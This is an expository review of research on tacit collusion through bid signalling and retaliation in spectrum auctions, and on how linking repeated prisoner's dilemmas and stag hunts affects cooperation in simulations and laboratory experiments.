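### Why the contested licences were not cheap

If retaliation helped companies win licences cheaply, those licences should have sold for less than similar ones. Cramton and Schwartz estimated what the licences would have sold for without retaliation, using features such as population growth, the number of early bidders and prices in previous auctions. The government seemed to have lost only $12 million to $17 million on them, more than half of it in Seattle. It also gained about $5.5 million from higher prices in the markets where companies were punished.

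Yet overall, the six companies paid an average of $2.52 per resident for D and E licences, while everyone else paid $4.34. Part of the gap was due to Sprint, which did not signal and paid $6.16. After allowing for Sprint and for differences between markets, Cramton and Schwartz still found that the six paid about $1.36 less per resident. The averages were almost the same for F licences, where competition was stronger, and the estimated discount was only 24 to 31 cents.

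These results are compatible because companies retaliate only when a rival is already driving up the price. Rochester's price, for example, nearly doubled between rounds 46 and 64. Where rivals are afraid to bid, the price stays low without any retaliation. Cramton and Schwartz compared this to price wars, which can keep prices high by deterring price cuts, even though prices are low during the war.

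The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (1998) reports that Corey Ford, the head of US West's bidding team, feared retaliation from Western, a competitor he thought was "a vindictive bidder". When his team outbid Western in Olympia, Washington, he left a Western executive a voicemail saying that one of US West's bids had been a mistake. Over the next 20 rounds, US West began bidding in 33 new markets and Western in 11, and neither bid where the other was the high bidder. The FCC proposed to fine US West $1.2 million for its contacts with Western and for failing to report them promptly. A search for retaliatory bids would have missed this episode because Ford acted before Western could retaliate.

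The discount may have other causes, though. Perhaps the companies that signalled were better at finding bargains, or wanted licences that few others did. Only six companies signalled, so it's hard to separate the effect of their threats from that of their skill as buyers.

### Why settle for one licence?

Bidders can have good reason to divide the licences early even without threats. Cramton and Schwartz explain this with an example in which two bidders, A and B, compete for two identical licences. Each bidder values a second licence as much as the first. Neither knows the other's value, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A single price rises from zero until the bidders together want no more than two licences, and they pay that final price for each licence they win.

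Suppose each licence is worth 80 to B, the price has reached 30, and A now wants only one licence. If B also settles for one, the auction ends and B gains 50. If B holds out for both while the price rises by 1, it pays 1 more for the licence it could already have had. A's value could be anything between 30 and 100, so there is about a 1 in 70 chance that A drops out during that rise, and B would then gain about 50 more from the second licence. That chance is worth about 0.71 to B, less than the extra 1 it pays, so holding out is not worthwhile.

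The same is true at any price p. If a licence is worth v to B, holding out for one more unit of price brings an expected gain of (v − p)/(100 − p), which is less than 1 whenever v is below 100. B should therefore settle for one licence as soon as A does. Each bidder can work this out about the other, so both settle at the start and pay nothing. At v = 80, B gains 80 this way, compared with an average of 64 from bidding for both licences until one side drops out.

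B may later regret the split. If each licence were worth only 30 to A, B could have won both at 30 each and gained 100. The split would also give A a licence that is worth 30 to A but 80 to B. X and Y increased the total value because each conceded the item it wanted less, but A and B may reduce it, and the seller loses the money they save.

When the licences differ, bidders also need to work out who gets which. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk, in *Collusion and equilibrium selection in auctions*, show how they can do this through their bids. Suppose one bidder values two items at 38 and 8, and the other values them at 36 and 29. Both start by bidding on the first item. When its price reaches 8, the second bidder switches to the other item, because winning that for 1 brings a gain of 28, while the first item at 9 would bring at most 27. Neither then bids on the other's item, because that would restart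 the competition. They pay 9 in total, instead of the 44 they would pay if they competed for both items.

Two German phone companies did something similar in a 1999 auction of ten blocks of spectrum. According to Klemperer, Mannesmann opened by bidding 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. New bids had to be at least 10 per cent higher, and 18.18 plus 10 per cent is almost exactly 20. T-Mobil understood this as an offer to split the blocks evenly at 20 million. It bid 20 million on the first five and did not bid on the others, and the auction ended after two rounds.

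### Hiding the digits and then the names

The FCC responded to the codes by making bidders choose amounts from a short menu instead of typing in their own, so they could no longer include a market number in a bid. Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, note that the FCC also limited how often bidders could withdraw bids.

Retaliation continued without the codes. In a 2006 auction, Cavalier Wireless outbid T-Mobile for Hawaii, which T-Mobile had held since round 55. In round 117, T-Mobile took Hawaii back and outbid Cavalier in Columbia, Missouri, its only bid there in the auction. Cavalier recovered Columbia in the next round and never bid for Hawaii again.

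In 2008 the FCC went further and hid the bidders' names until the auction was over. Bajari and Yeo compared the two auctions and found that bouts of apparent retaliation fell from 38 to 17 by their strictest definition, although the 2008 auction had more than twice as many bids. They warned that the licences and the industry had changed too, so the new rule may not explain the whole fall.

At least some of the 17 bouts in 2008 were probably coincidences, because bidders could not see whom they were outbidding. The method may therefore have counted some coincidences among the 38 bouts in 2006 as well.

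Hiding bidders' names makes it harder for companies to learn from each other's bids what a licence might be worth. MetroPCS argued that small companies needed to know who else was bidding in order to reassure their lenders. In a letter on behalf of AT&T, Cramton argued that anonymity would make the auction less efficient. He and Schwartz had earlier suggested offering small companies the same discounts on the D and E licences as on the F licences, to attract more competition for D and E.

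### Is one auction a repeated game?

Players in a repeated game receive a payoff in every round, but bidders in an auction pay only the bids that win at the end, so the rounds are more like offers and threats in a negotiation. Patience hardly matters, because nobody gains by placing a high bid early.

But the auction resembles an endless game in that it has no known last round from which cooperation can unravel. A new bid on any licence keeps the bidding open on all of them, so a company that breaks a bargain always gives its rival a chance to respond. Klemperer considers adding a known last round by ending an ascending auction with a single round of sealed bids. A company could then bid for its rival's licence without fear of retaliation in that auction.

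Prices also cannot fall when the bidders stop retaliating. X and Y can return to their full payoffs after a round of punishment, but once McLeod had raised its own bid in Waterloo, it could not get the old price back. Each punishment also leaves less room for further threats, because a bidder will give up a licence once it costs more than it is worth. A company can avoid this problem by withdrawing its retaliatory bid, which lets the rival recover the licence at its old price. In round 170 Omnipoint did this to NextWave on two licences, using the code for Toledo, Ohio. It bid for both again in the next round at slightly lower prices, and NextWave gave up Toledo.

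The theory of repeated games applies more directly when the same companies meet in one auction after another. They can punish a broken bargain in a later auction, where prices start low again. They can also take turns buying everything, which is better than splitting each sale if the items are worth more together. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk ran repeated laboratory auctions in which bidders could communicate only through their bids. Pairs of bidders often learned to keep prices low, and many took turns when the items were worth more together.

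## Simulated players in two games at once

The bidders in those laboratory auctions had to learn by trial and error that taking turns was profitable. Bernheim and Whinston had worked out which arrangements rivals in several markets could sustain, but not how the rivals would find one. Donahue, Hauser and colleagues studied this in *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games* (2020), using computer simulations in which players copy whoever is doing well, without using any game theory.

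### Two games, fifty players

In the simulations, pairs of players repeat two games side by side. In each game, a player can cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 5 in one game and 3 in the other. Defecting changes neither payoff. Both games are additive prisoner's dilemmas, like the two-item example.

With the grim trigger, the threshold discount factor would be 1/5 for the high-benefit game, 1/3 for the low-benefit game, and 1/4 for the two linked together. At a discount factor of 0.3, players could cooperate in the low-benefit game only by linking it to the other. But Donahue and colleagues assumed that the games never end and that players don't discount the future, so players can cooperate in both games without linkage. Linkage can help here only by making cooperation easier to find or harder to disrupt.

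A player's strategy depends only on the other player's last moves. Without linkage, it consists of four probabilities, which are the chances of cooperating in each game after the other player cooperated or defected in that game. With linkage, it consists of eight, one for each game after each of the four possible combinations of the other player's last moves. A linked player can still treat the games separately by basing the probabilities for each game only on the other player's last move in that game.

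All fifty players start by always defecting. Everyone plays everyone else, and then one player gets a chance to change strategy. Usually this player picks another at random and compares payoffs. The chance of copying the other's strategy is 88 per cent if the other earns 1 more per round, 50 per cent if they earn the same and 12 per cent if the other earns 1 less. Occasionally the player tries a random strategy instead. This is so rare that each new strategy either spreads to everybody or dies out before the next one appears.

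Over 1,000 simulations, the average cooperation rates were:

| | High-benefit game | Low-benefit game |
|---|---|---|
| Unlinked | 74.1% | 37.5% |
| Linked | 87.2% | 64.4% |

Without linkage, populations most often cooperated in the high-benefit game and defected in the low-benefit one. With linkage, most populations cooperated in both. Cooperation rose even in the high-benefit game, although defection in the low-benefit game could now spread to it.

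The linked players who cooperated had mostly arrived at similar strategies. They almost always cooperated if the other player had just cooperated in both games. If the other player had defected in either game, they cooperated less in both, and it made little difference which game it was. Donahue and colleagues call this linked tit for tat, although it forgives some defections, as generous tit for tat does.

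### How much a player can forgive

Suppose Y always cooperates after X cooperates. Without linkage, Y can cooperate after X defects with probability at most 1 − c/b in each game, where c is the cost of cooperating and b the benefit. This is the limit for generous tit for tat, and it equals 2/3 in the low-benefit game and 4/5 in the high-benefit game.

With linkage, Y can punish the same defection in two places. Let p now be the probability that Y cooperates in the high-benefit game after X's defection, and q the probability that it cooperates in the low-benefit game. A single defection, in either game, saves X 1 and costs it 5(1 − p) + 3(1 − q) on average in the next round, so it doesn't pay if

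5(1 − p) + 3(1 − q) ≥ 1.

This limits only a weighted average of Y's forgiveness: (5p + 3q)/8 can be at most 7/8. If X defects in both games it saves 2, so the right-hand side becomes 2 and the average can be at most 3/4. Y can divide the punishment between the games as it likes:

| X defects in | Highest average forgiveness | Highest p if Y forgives fully in the low-benefit game | Highest q if Y forgives fully in the high-benefit game |
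|---|---|---|---|
| one game | 7/8 | 0.8 | 2/3 |
| both games | 3/4 | 0.6 | 1/3 |

If X defects in the low-benefit game, for example, Y can keep cooperating there every time, provided it cooperates with probability at most 0.8 in the high-benefit game. X then saves 1 by defecting but faces at least a one-in-five chance of losing 5.

Because the limits are looser, a player who experiments at random is more likely to hit on a strategy that sustains cooperation. Among strategies that always return full cooperation and have their other probabilities drawn at random, 53 per cent (0.8 × 2/3) make defection unprofitable without linkage, and 81 per cent do with it. If both games had a benefit of 3, the figures would be 44 and 69 per cent. Under Bernheim and Whinston's irrelevance result, linkage doesn't change what firms in identical markets can sustain. It doesn't change what players can sustain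 here either, and only increases the number of ways to sustain it.

Linking the games also makes permanent defection less secure. Among strategies that respond to defection in both games by defecting in both, about one in 15 gives the other player no reason to cooperate when the games are separate. When the games are linked, only about one in 6,750 does, because a random linked strategy nearly always rewards some kind of concession enough to make it worthwhile.

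Linkage also helped a cooperative strategy last once it had taken over. With linkage, more than 18,000 random newcomers appeared before one displaced a strategy that sustained cooperation in both games, compared with about 1,000 without linkage. The replacement was also more likely to be cooperative when the games were linked.

### Longer memories

Donahue and colleagues also let players take account of their own last moves. Unlinked players then tended to use win-stay lose-shift in the high-benefit game and something like the grim trigger in the low-benefit game. Linked players came close to "cooperate if coordinated", a rule under which a player cooperates in every game if the two players' moves matched in each game in the last round, and otherwise defects in every game.

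Like win-stay lose-shift, this rule punishes a defection with one round of mutual defection, which is enough to sustain cooperation if the benefit is at least twice the cost. Win-stay lose-shift has to meet that condition in each game, but the linked rule only has to meet it for the two games combined. With benefits of 4 and 1.5 and a cost of 1 in each game, win-stay lose-shift can't sustain cooperation in the second game, because 1.5 is less than twice the cost. The linked rule can sustain it in both, because the total benefit of 5.5 is more than twice the total cost of 2.

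A constant defector can still exploit a player who uses "cooperate if coordinated". After both players defect in both games, their moves match, so the player using the rule cooperates again. With benefits of 5 and 3, the defector gets 8 every other round, an average of 4, while its opponent averages −1. The defector would average 6 by cooperating, so the rule is still an equilibrium, but a player who uses it will do badly against many defectors.

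In *A Successful Strategy for Multichannel Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, presented at a 2024 conference on artificial intelligence, Wang, Cao and colleagues proposed a strategy that instead counts each player's defections in both games since the start. In their simulations, the strategy cooperates in both games while the opponent has defected at most two more times than it has, defects in one game when the gap is three or four, and defects in both when the gap is wider. Against an opponent that always defects, it cooperates five times over the first three rounds and then stops.

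Over a long game, both players defect equally often. That doesn't guarantee equal payoffs, because an opponent could defect in the game where the benefit is 5 and suffer retaliation in the one where it is 3. But if the strategy retaliates first in the game with more at stake, its user never averages a lower payoff than the opponent, even if players make mistakes. Two players who both use it cooperate fully when there are no mistakes, and neither can gain by switching. With mistakes, a player can gain slightly by switching, because each accidental defection by the other narrows the difference between their defection counts and allows one extra defection without retaliation.

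Wang and colleagues tested their strategy in populations against ten others, one at a time. It replaced nine of them, in most cases after starting with only 0.1 per cent of the population. The exception was unconditional cooperation, which does just as well as the new strategy when only the two are present. The ten didn't include linked tit for tat, and most were single-game strategies applied to each game separately. Since tit for tat's results depended so much on which opponents were present, testing the new strategy against ten rivals one at a time provides fairly weak evidence.

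Linkage adds less to the control that Press and Dyson discovered, in which one player uses a "zero-determinant" strategy to fix a relation between the two players' payoffs. Ueda (2025), in *Properties of zero-determinant strategies in multichannel games*, proved that a player can use such a strategy to equalise the two players' total payoffs across several symmetric games only if one that equalises payoffs exists for each game alone. Prisoner's dilemmas meet this condition, because tit for tat equalises payoffs in each. *Payoff Control in Multichannel Games* (2025) gives conditions under which one player can steer an opponent who is still learning towards a chosen equilibrium. Ueda said it was unknown whether the results on zero-determinant strategies help to explain how cooperation evolves.

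### When the other game is with somebody else

Two years before the multichannel model, some of the same researchers found that connections between games hinder reciprocity. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) models players who each have a separate game with each of several partners. For example, Bob plays tit for tat with both Alice and Charlie. Alice has just cooperated with him, so he should cooperate with her. But Charlie defected in Bob's most recent game, and with some probability γ Bob responds to that instead and defects against Alice. The model works the same way whether Bob is deliberately passing on Charlie's treatment of him or has confused the two partners.

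If everyone else plays tit for tat, a single constant defector eventually destroys cooperation in the whole group, however small γ is. Tit-for-tat players pass defections on and never forgive them, while the defector keeps adding new ones. Generous tit for tat limits the damage. On a grid of 25 players with γ = 0.5, when the others forgave a third of defections, only the defector's neighbours suffered much.

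Crosstalk also weakens the punishment itself. In a large group with one defector, a partner who forgives with probability q cooperates with the defector with probability γ + (1 − γ)q, because with probability γ the partner is responding to someone else, who almost certainly cooperated. Defection doesn't pay if

b − c ≥ b[γ + (1 − γ)q], or (1 − γ)(1 − q) ≥ c/b.

With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 1/3, the group can tolerate a γ of up to 0.5. In groups of 16 where everyone played everyone, Reiter and colleagues put the limit at 0.41. When the 16 were arranged in a circle and played only their two neighbors, the limit was 0.85, because a player's previous partner was often also the current one, in which case crosstalk had no effect.

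So forgiveness is needed to stop defection from spreading, but it also makes defection more profitable. As γ rises from zero, the level of forgiveness that gives cooperators the largest lead over a defector first rises and then falls. Once crosstalk is common, cooperators can't stop the spread, and they do better to keep the defector's payoff down by forgiving less.

The two models differ in who bears the punishment. If X defects and Y retaliates in another game with X, X bears the whole loss. But when Bob responds to Charlie's defection by defecting against Alice, the loss falls on Alice, who did nothing wrong, and Charlie may lose little. Another difference is that Donahue and colleagues let players learn whether to link their games, while Reiter and colleagues imposed the link.

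In *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe (2025) let players learn whether to link their two games, both when they played the games with one partner and when they had a different partner in each. The benefits were the same, 5 and 3, but the players learned differently, by comparing their payoff with what a random alternative strategy would have earned them. When players had to treat the games separately, cooperation was the same with one partner or two. When they could link the games, cooperation rose with one partner and fell with two. Whether the partner is the same in both games therefore matters even when nobody imposes the link.

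Surprisingly, the players with two partners cooperated less, even though they learned to link their two games very little. Many of the random strategies they tried probably responded to the wrong partner, which made cooperation a less reliable way to earn cooperation back.

When Rossetti and colleagues made players sometimes confuse what had happened in the two games, cooperation fell slightly if players had a different partner in each game but rose if they had the same partner in both. A linked strategy that responds to a defection in the same way in either game loses nothing from this confusion, while a strategy that treats the games separately punishes in the wrong game. Other limitations were more harmful. If players judged a change of strategy in one game without considering its effects in the other, cooperation with the same partner could fall below the level in a single game.

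Most people interact with some, but not all, of the same partners in different parts of life. Basak and Sengupta (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in multichannel games on multiplex networks*, varied the overlap between two networks of 100 players, with one game played on each. Players could link the games only with neighbours they had in both networks. When each player had 20 neighbours per network, linkage lowered overall cooperation unless about 70 per cent of the connections were shared. Players with few shared neighbours hardly cooperated with them. This may be because a strategy used with only one or two neighbours has little effect on a player's total payoff, so imitation does little to improve the strategy.

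### From simulated populations to people and states

The cooperation rates in these simulations depend heavily on the setting. Donahue and colleagues found 37.5 per cent cooperation in the unlinked low-benefit game when everyone played everyone. With the same payoffs but only four neighbours for each player, Basak and Sengupta found 80.6 per cent, because cooperators could form clusters and benefit one another. The 64.4 per cent rate for linked games is therefore not a prediction of how often two governments would cooperate if they linked their disputes.

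The comparison between linked and unlinked players is more reliable. It held when Donahue and colleagues changed the population size, the error rate and the strength of imitation, and Rossetti and colleagues confirmed it with a different learning rule. But it doesn't extend to every game. Two players who already want to cooperate whenever they expect the other to cooperate need no threat, and linkage slightly reduced cooperation in one such game.

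Sometimes the result depends on how players learn. In one of Basak and Sengupta's versions, players could change their strategy for only one game at a time. The populations settled on a strategy of cooperating in both games after the other player had defected in both. A constant defector would have earned 8 a round against this strategy, more than the 6 from mutual cooperation. But to become constant defectors, players first had to start defecting in just one game, and players using the strategy punished that in both. When players could change both strategies at once, the populations did not settle on this strategy.

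Imitation can raise cooperation even when nobody retaliates. In *Emergent route towards cooperation in interacting games* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2021), players on a grid either cooperated or defected in each of two prisoner's dilemmas. In the most extreme version, a player deciding whether to copy a neighbour's move in one game looked only at payoffs in the other. Nearly everyone ended up cooperating in both games, at levels of temptation that eliminated cooperation when the games were separate. Players who cooperated in both games formed clusters and earned well in both, so their neighbours copied them. The effect disappeared in populations without neighbourhoods.

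States don't learn like this. There are fewer than two hundred of them, they differ greatly in what they want, and no pair of governments will go through 18,000 experiments. They don't choose strategies at random either. The rise from 53 to 81 per cent was calculated by treating every combination of probabilities as equally likely, while a trade ministry considers a few options, most of them close to what it did last time. If its officials never think of linking one dispute to another, they won't use a linked strategy, however many would work.

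The simulations show that players can come to link their games without planning to, by keeping strategies that work. A government or person who retaliates in a different dispute may therefore be acting from a habit that has worked before, without calculation. But the simulations can't show that people who link their games will cooperate more. When Rossetti and colleagues had volunteers play two games at once, the volunteers linked the games they played with a single partner, but they cooperated less than people who played only one game.

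## Laboratory tests of two games with one partner

*Multigame Contact* (Laferrière, Montez and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which 436 students in Lausanne each played two repeated prisoner's dilemmas at once. Some played both games with the same partner, and others played each with a different partner. Having the same partner should make cooperation easier to sustain, because players can retaliate in both games, as airlines can on their shared routes. The students did link their games, but this did not reliably raise cooperation.

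### One hard game and one easy game

Both games paid 135 points for mutual cooperation, 60 for mutual defection and 45 for cooperating alone. They differed only in the temptation, the payoff for defecting on a cooperative partner, which was 216 points in the hard game and 144 in the easy one. This was 81 points more than mutual cooperation paid in the hard game, but only 9 more in the easy game. If the partner then retaliated permanently, the defector lost 75 points a round in either game.

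| | T | R | P | S | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard game | 216 | 135 | 60 | 45 | 81/156 = 0.52 |
| Easy game | 144 | 135 | 60 | 45 | 9/84 = 0.11 |
| Both games, linked | 360 | 270 | 120 | 90 | 90/240 = 0.38 |

The bottom row adds the two games together, as for the linked airline routes.

The students knew the chance of another round, which was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. According to the theory, the most cooperation they could sustain was:

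| Chance of another round | With one partner | With two partners |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | neither game | neither game |
| 0.5 | both games | easy game only |
| 0.9 | both games | both games |

Strictly, then, having one partner should matter only when the chance of another round is 0.5. But earlier experiments had found that cooperation rises gradually as that chance moves further above the threshold, so having one partner might have been expected to help at 0.9 too.

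Each match lasted at least three rounds, after which it could end at random. Without the guaranteed rounds, most matches with a 0.1 chance of another round would have ended before anyone could respond to a defection. The students got new partners after each match and played about 100 rounds in all.

### When linking does harm

In the working-paper version of the study, Montez and colleagues point out that, under the theory, linking the games prevents cooperation between 0.11 and 0.38 that two players could otherwise have had.

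Suppose the chance of another round is 0.25. In the easy game alone, lasting cooperation is worth 180 points and defection 164, so players can cooperate. Now suppose each player will respond to any defection by defecting in both games for ever, a threat that sustains cooperation in both when another round is likely enough. At 0.25, lasting cooperation in both games is worth 360 points, but defecting in both is worth 400. Both players therefore defect in both games and get 120 points a round, when they could have had 195 by cooperating in the easy game and both defecting in the hard one.

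None of the three probabilities in the experiment fell in this range, so the students' behaviour is not a direct test of the point.

Linking can also do harm at higher discount factors if players sometimes defect by mistake or misread each other's moves. Charles Thomas and Robert Willig called this problem contagion in a 2006 analysis. Suppose two parties use the grim trigger, and an accident looks like a defection in 1 per cent of rounds in one game and 20 per cent in the other. Cooperation lasts an average of 100 rounds in the first game and 5 in the second if the parties keep the games separate. If they link them, an accident in either game ends cooperation in both, after about 5 rounds on average. Thomas and Willig showed that this loss can outweigh the benefit of a stronger threat when players observe moves in one game very poorly.

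### Both games or neither

At 0.5, where the theory predicted a difference, students with one partner cooperated 42 per cent of the time in the hard game, compared with 37 per cent for those with two partners. In the easy game the figures were 57 and 55 per cent. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and there was no clear difference at 0.1 or 0.9 either.

The experiment could have missed a modest effect. Students met only others in their own group, and at 0.5 there were only six groups of each kind. Laferrière (2022) estimated in *Winner-Take-All Markets, Multigame Contact and Cooperation* that a later experiment with the same number of groups could reliably detect a difference of about 10 percentage points, so this experiment would often miss a true effect of 5 points.

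The outcomes differed more than the averages did. This table gives the percentage of rounds in which a player and the partner or partners achieved mutual cooperation:

| Chance of another round | Partners | In both games | In one game | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | one | 10 | 19 | 71 |
| 0.1 | two | 7 | 30 | 63 |
| 0.5 | one | 24 | 18 | 58 |
| 0.5 | two | 14 | 33 | 53 |
| 0.9 | one | 46 | 15 | 39 |
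| 0.9 | two | 32 | 36 | 33 |

Full cooperation and full defection were both more common with one partner, which Laferrière and colleagues called a "double-edged sword". The evidence is strongest at 0.5 and weakest at 0.1, where the difference could be chance.

However, some of this pattern would appear even if nobody linked the two games, because people who cooperate in one game tend to cooperate in the other. Suppose half of all people cooperate in any game with anyone who cooperates back, and the other half never cooperate. With one partner, a player has a 1/4 chance of mutual cooperation in both games and a 3/4 chance of it in neither. With two partners, the chances are 1/8 for both games, 1/4 for only one and 5/8 for neither. The chance of mutual cooperation in any given game is 1/4 either way.

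### Did the players link their games?

Players' reactions are better evidence. Consider a player at 0.5 who had cooperated in both games but met with cooperation in only one. Laferrière reports what such players did next:

| Next move | One partner | Two partners |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in both games | 25% | 15% |
| Cooperate in one and defect in the other | 45% | 68% |
| Defect in both games | 30% | 17% |

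Players with one partner were more likely to treat the two games alike. They defected in both more often, as the theory predicts, but they also fully forgave the defection more often.

Laferrière also looked at everyone who had been cooperating in both games and then defected in at least one, for whatever reason. Their odds of defecting in both games instead of just one were 2.86 times as high with one partner as with two. The ratio was about the same at 0.1 and somewhat higher at 0.9.

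Some of this may have been self-defence rather than punishment. If Y defects in the hard game, X may conclude that Y is the sort of person who will defect in the easy game too, and X may defect there for protection. When X has a different partner in each game, X learns nothing from Y's conduct about the other partner. But whether X is punishing Y or acting in self-defence, Y has the same reason to be careful, since Y loses X's cooperation in both games.

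A rough calculation suggests why this deterred so little. Suppose the reactions in the table lasted for the rest of the match, and players who defected in only one game chose the one in which they had been cheated. From the third round on, a player who defected in the hard game would gain 81 points immediately but later lose about 79 with one partner and 64 with two. Linking the games increased the deterrent, but only to about half of the 150 points the player would have lost if retaliation in both games had been certain. The extra forgiveness offset part of the extra punishment.

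### Playing the hard game first

In a second experiment, with 128 new students and a 0.5 chance of another round, the players chose their moves in the hard game, saw the result and then played the easy game in the same round. This should make no difference when the games are played with two different partners, but a player with one partner can no longer collect both temptations, because a partner cheated in the hard game can retaliate straight away in the easy game.

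A player who defects in the hard game now gains 81 points but loses 75 within the same round, for a net gain of 6. Waiting to defect in the easy game is slightly better, because it gains 9. Either way, the defector loses 150 points in every later round, so the threshold is 9/(9 + 150), or 0.06. This is lower than the threshold of 0.11 for the easy game alone, so there is no longer a range in which players should avoid linking.

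| | One partner | Two partners |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the hard game | 59% | 47% |
| Cooperation in the easy game | 61% | 67% |
| Mutual cooperation in both games | 41% | 23% |
| Mutual cooperation in one game | 10% | 37% |
| Mutual cooperation in neither | 49% | 40% |

The results fit the theory better here. Cooperation in the hard game was 12 points higher with one partner, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Cooperation in the easy game was 6 points lower, which may be due to chance, but the drop offset enough of the gain to leave overall cooperation nearly the same, at 60 and 57 per cent.

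Players also linked the games more strongly with one partner than with two. When a player cooperated in the hard game and the partner defected, the player then defected in the easy game 60 per cent of the time with one partner and 27 per cent with two. People seem more willing to use the second game as punishment when it immediately follows the offence.

Cooperation was also about 10 points higher with two partners than in the first experiment, which the theory doesn't explain. The two experiments took place months apart with different students, so the order of play may not be the reason.

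### One game compared with two

Everyone in Lausanne played two games, so the experiment could not show whether people cooperate less simply because they have two games to think about. Rossetti and colleagues added a group that played only one game. Their 316 students at the University of Exeter could give up 2 points so that a partner received 4 in the high-benefit game or 3 in the low-benefit game. They played at least 20 rounds, after which each further round had a 50 per cent chance of happening.

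| Cooperation over the first 20 rounds | One game only | Two games, same partner | Two games, different partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-benefit game | 78.6% | 60.5% | 62.4% |
| Low-benefit game | 70.3% | 54.0% | 52.2% |

Playing two games lowered cooperation by 16 to 18 percentage points, and it made almost no difference whether the partner was the same in both. (The evidence for a fall is weakest in the low-benefit game with the same partner, where the p-value was 0.056.)

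As in Lausanne, players who had the same partner in both games linked the games. In the low-benefit game, they cooperated about 88 per cent of the time after the partner had cooperated in both games, but only 45 per cent after the partner had cooperated in that game alone. When players had a different partner in each game, the figures were 82 and 72 per cent.

But retaliation can't have started the decline, because cooperation was already lower in the first round, when no one had anything to retaliate against. The lower first-round cooperation also counts against poor memory as the cause, because players had no results to confuse yet. In addition, confusing the results of the two games raised cooperation between players with one partner in Rossetti and colleagues' learning model.

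Another version of the model, in which players sometimes carry their choice in one game over into the other, fits the experiment better. If this happened often enough, simulated players who played both games with one partner could cooperate less than players with a single game. It could also affect the first round if a student who was wary of the low-benefit game defected in both. Rossetti and colleagues thought that people might treat playing two games at once as a different kind of task.

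The design left less room for linkage to support cooperation than the Lausanne experiment did. After the twentieth round, the chance of another was 50 per cent. That just met the threshold of 0.5 for the high-benefit game but fell short of the pooled threshold of 4/7, or 0.57. Players who reasoned backwards from that phase would have known that full cooperation in both games couldn't last. But cooperation was steady over the first 20 rounds, so few players seem to have reasoned that way.

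The effect of playing two games may also explain some of the disagreement among earlier experiments, most of which simulated firms competing in several markets. According to Montez and colleagues, experiments by Robert Feinberg and Roger Sherman, by Owen Phillips and Charles Mason, and by Andreas Freitag, Catherine Roux and Christian Thöni gave some support to the idea that contact in more markets increases cooperation. An experiment by Werner Güth and three colleagues found no effect. *Experimental Multimarket Contact Inhibits Cooperation*, a 2016 article by Yang, Kawamura and Ogawa, reported a negative effect, but it compared people playing one game with people playing two, so it could not separate the effect of sharing a partner from the effect of having more to do.

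### A game with nothing to gain by cheating

Linkage should be especially useful when one of the two games already has a good equilibrium that players can withhold. In a stag hunt, for example, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each wants to hunt stag if the other does, so neither has a reason to cheat. But hunting stag is risky if the other might not turn up.

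Laferrière, Montez and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay of Cooperation and Coordination in Indefinitely Repeated Games*, paired a stag hunt with a prisoner's dilemma. An earlier account of the experiment, in Laferrière's thesis, describes 340 students and a 0.5 chance of another round. In both games, players got 135 points each if both cooperated or hunted stag, and 60 each if both defected or hunted hare. Defecting against a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma earned 228, so sustaining cooperation in that game alone required a 0.55 chance of another round, slightly more than the experiment offered. Threatening to hunt hare after any defection could lower the required chance to 0.38, or to 0.11 if the prisoner's dilemma came first in each round.

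| Order of play | Partners | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Hunted stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | one | 33% | 68% |
| Both at once | two | 40% | 79% |
| Prisoner's dilemma first | one | 44% | 71% |
| Prisoner's dilemma first | two | 40% | 78% |

In the thesis, none of these differences between one partner and two was statistically clear on its own. The 2025 paper concluded that having one partner can reduce cooperation and stag hunting, and that it lowers payoffs.

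Carrying out the threat to hunt hare would lose X and Y 75 points each per round in a game that was going well, only because Y had defected in the other one. The threat is believable in the narrow sense that X should hunt hare if X expects Y to do so, but X would much rather they both kept hunting stag. When the prisoner's dilemma came first, players who had just been cheated in the opening round hunted hare 26 per cent of the time with one partner, compared with 12 per cent with two. Many players kept hunting stag and retaliated only in the game where the defection had occurred. Defectors therefore had a good chance of escaping the heavier punishment, and the players who did impose it spoiled the stag hunt as well.

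### Why linking did not help more

Contagion is part of the explanation, even though nobody in these experiments could misread a move. The linked grim trigger does no harm only if its threat prevents every defection. In the first Lausanne experiment, at 0.5, 24 per cent of players with one partner defected in at least one game immediately after a round of full cooperation. Any player who responded to a defection in one game by retaliating in both ended cooperation in both. But contagion can't be the whole explanation, because at 0.9 only 6 per cent of players defected after full cooperation, which left much less defection to spread, and having one partner still did not raise average cooperation.

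Mental load explains well the difference between playing one game and playing two in Exeter. It does not explain why players with one partner did no better than players with two, since both groups made the same number of decisions. Montez and colleagues also found no sign that practice helped players with one partner earn more, relative to the others, in the second half of their matches.

Linkage could be a disadvantage even at 0.5 if a player is pessimistic about the partner. Suppose, ignoring the guaranteed rounds, that X thinks Y either plays the grim trigger or always defects. In the easy game alone, X should cooperate if the chance that Y plays the grim trigger is above about 19 per cent. If the games are linked, X risks losing 15 points in both games rather than in just one, and also faces the hard game's larger temptation to defect. X should then cooperate only if the chance is above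 33 per cent. A player who puts it at 25 per cent would therefore cooperate in the easy game alone but defect in both games if they were linked.

*Coordination and Cooperation* offers some support for this explanation. It found that people who hunt stag in a simple stag hunt are also more likely to cooperate in repeated games, perhaps because uncertainty about the other player deters them less. However, in matches at 0.5, 60 per cent of Lausanne players with one partner began by cooperating in both games, and only 24 per cent by defecting in both. The guaranteed rounds also made cooperation safer to try than the calculation assumes. Pessimism probably influenced a minority at the start, and more people once a partner had defected.

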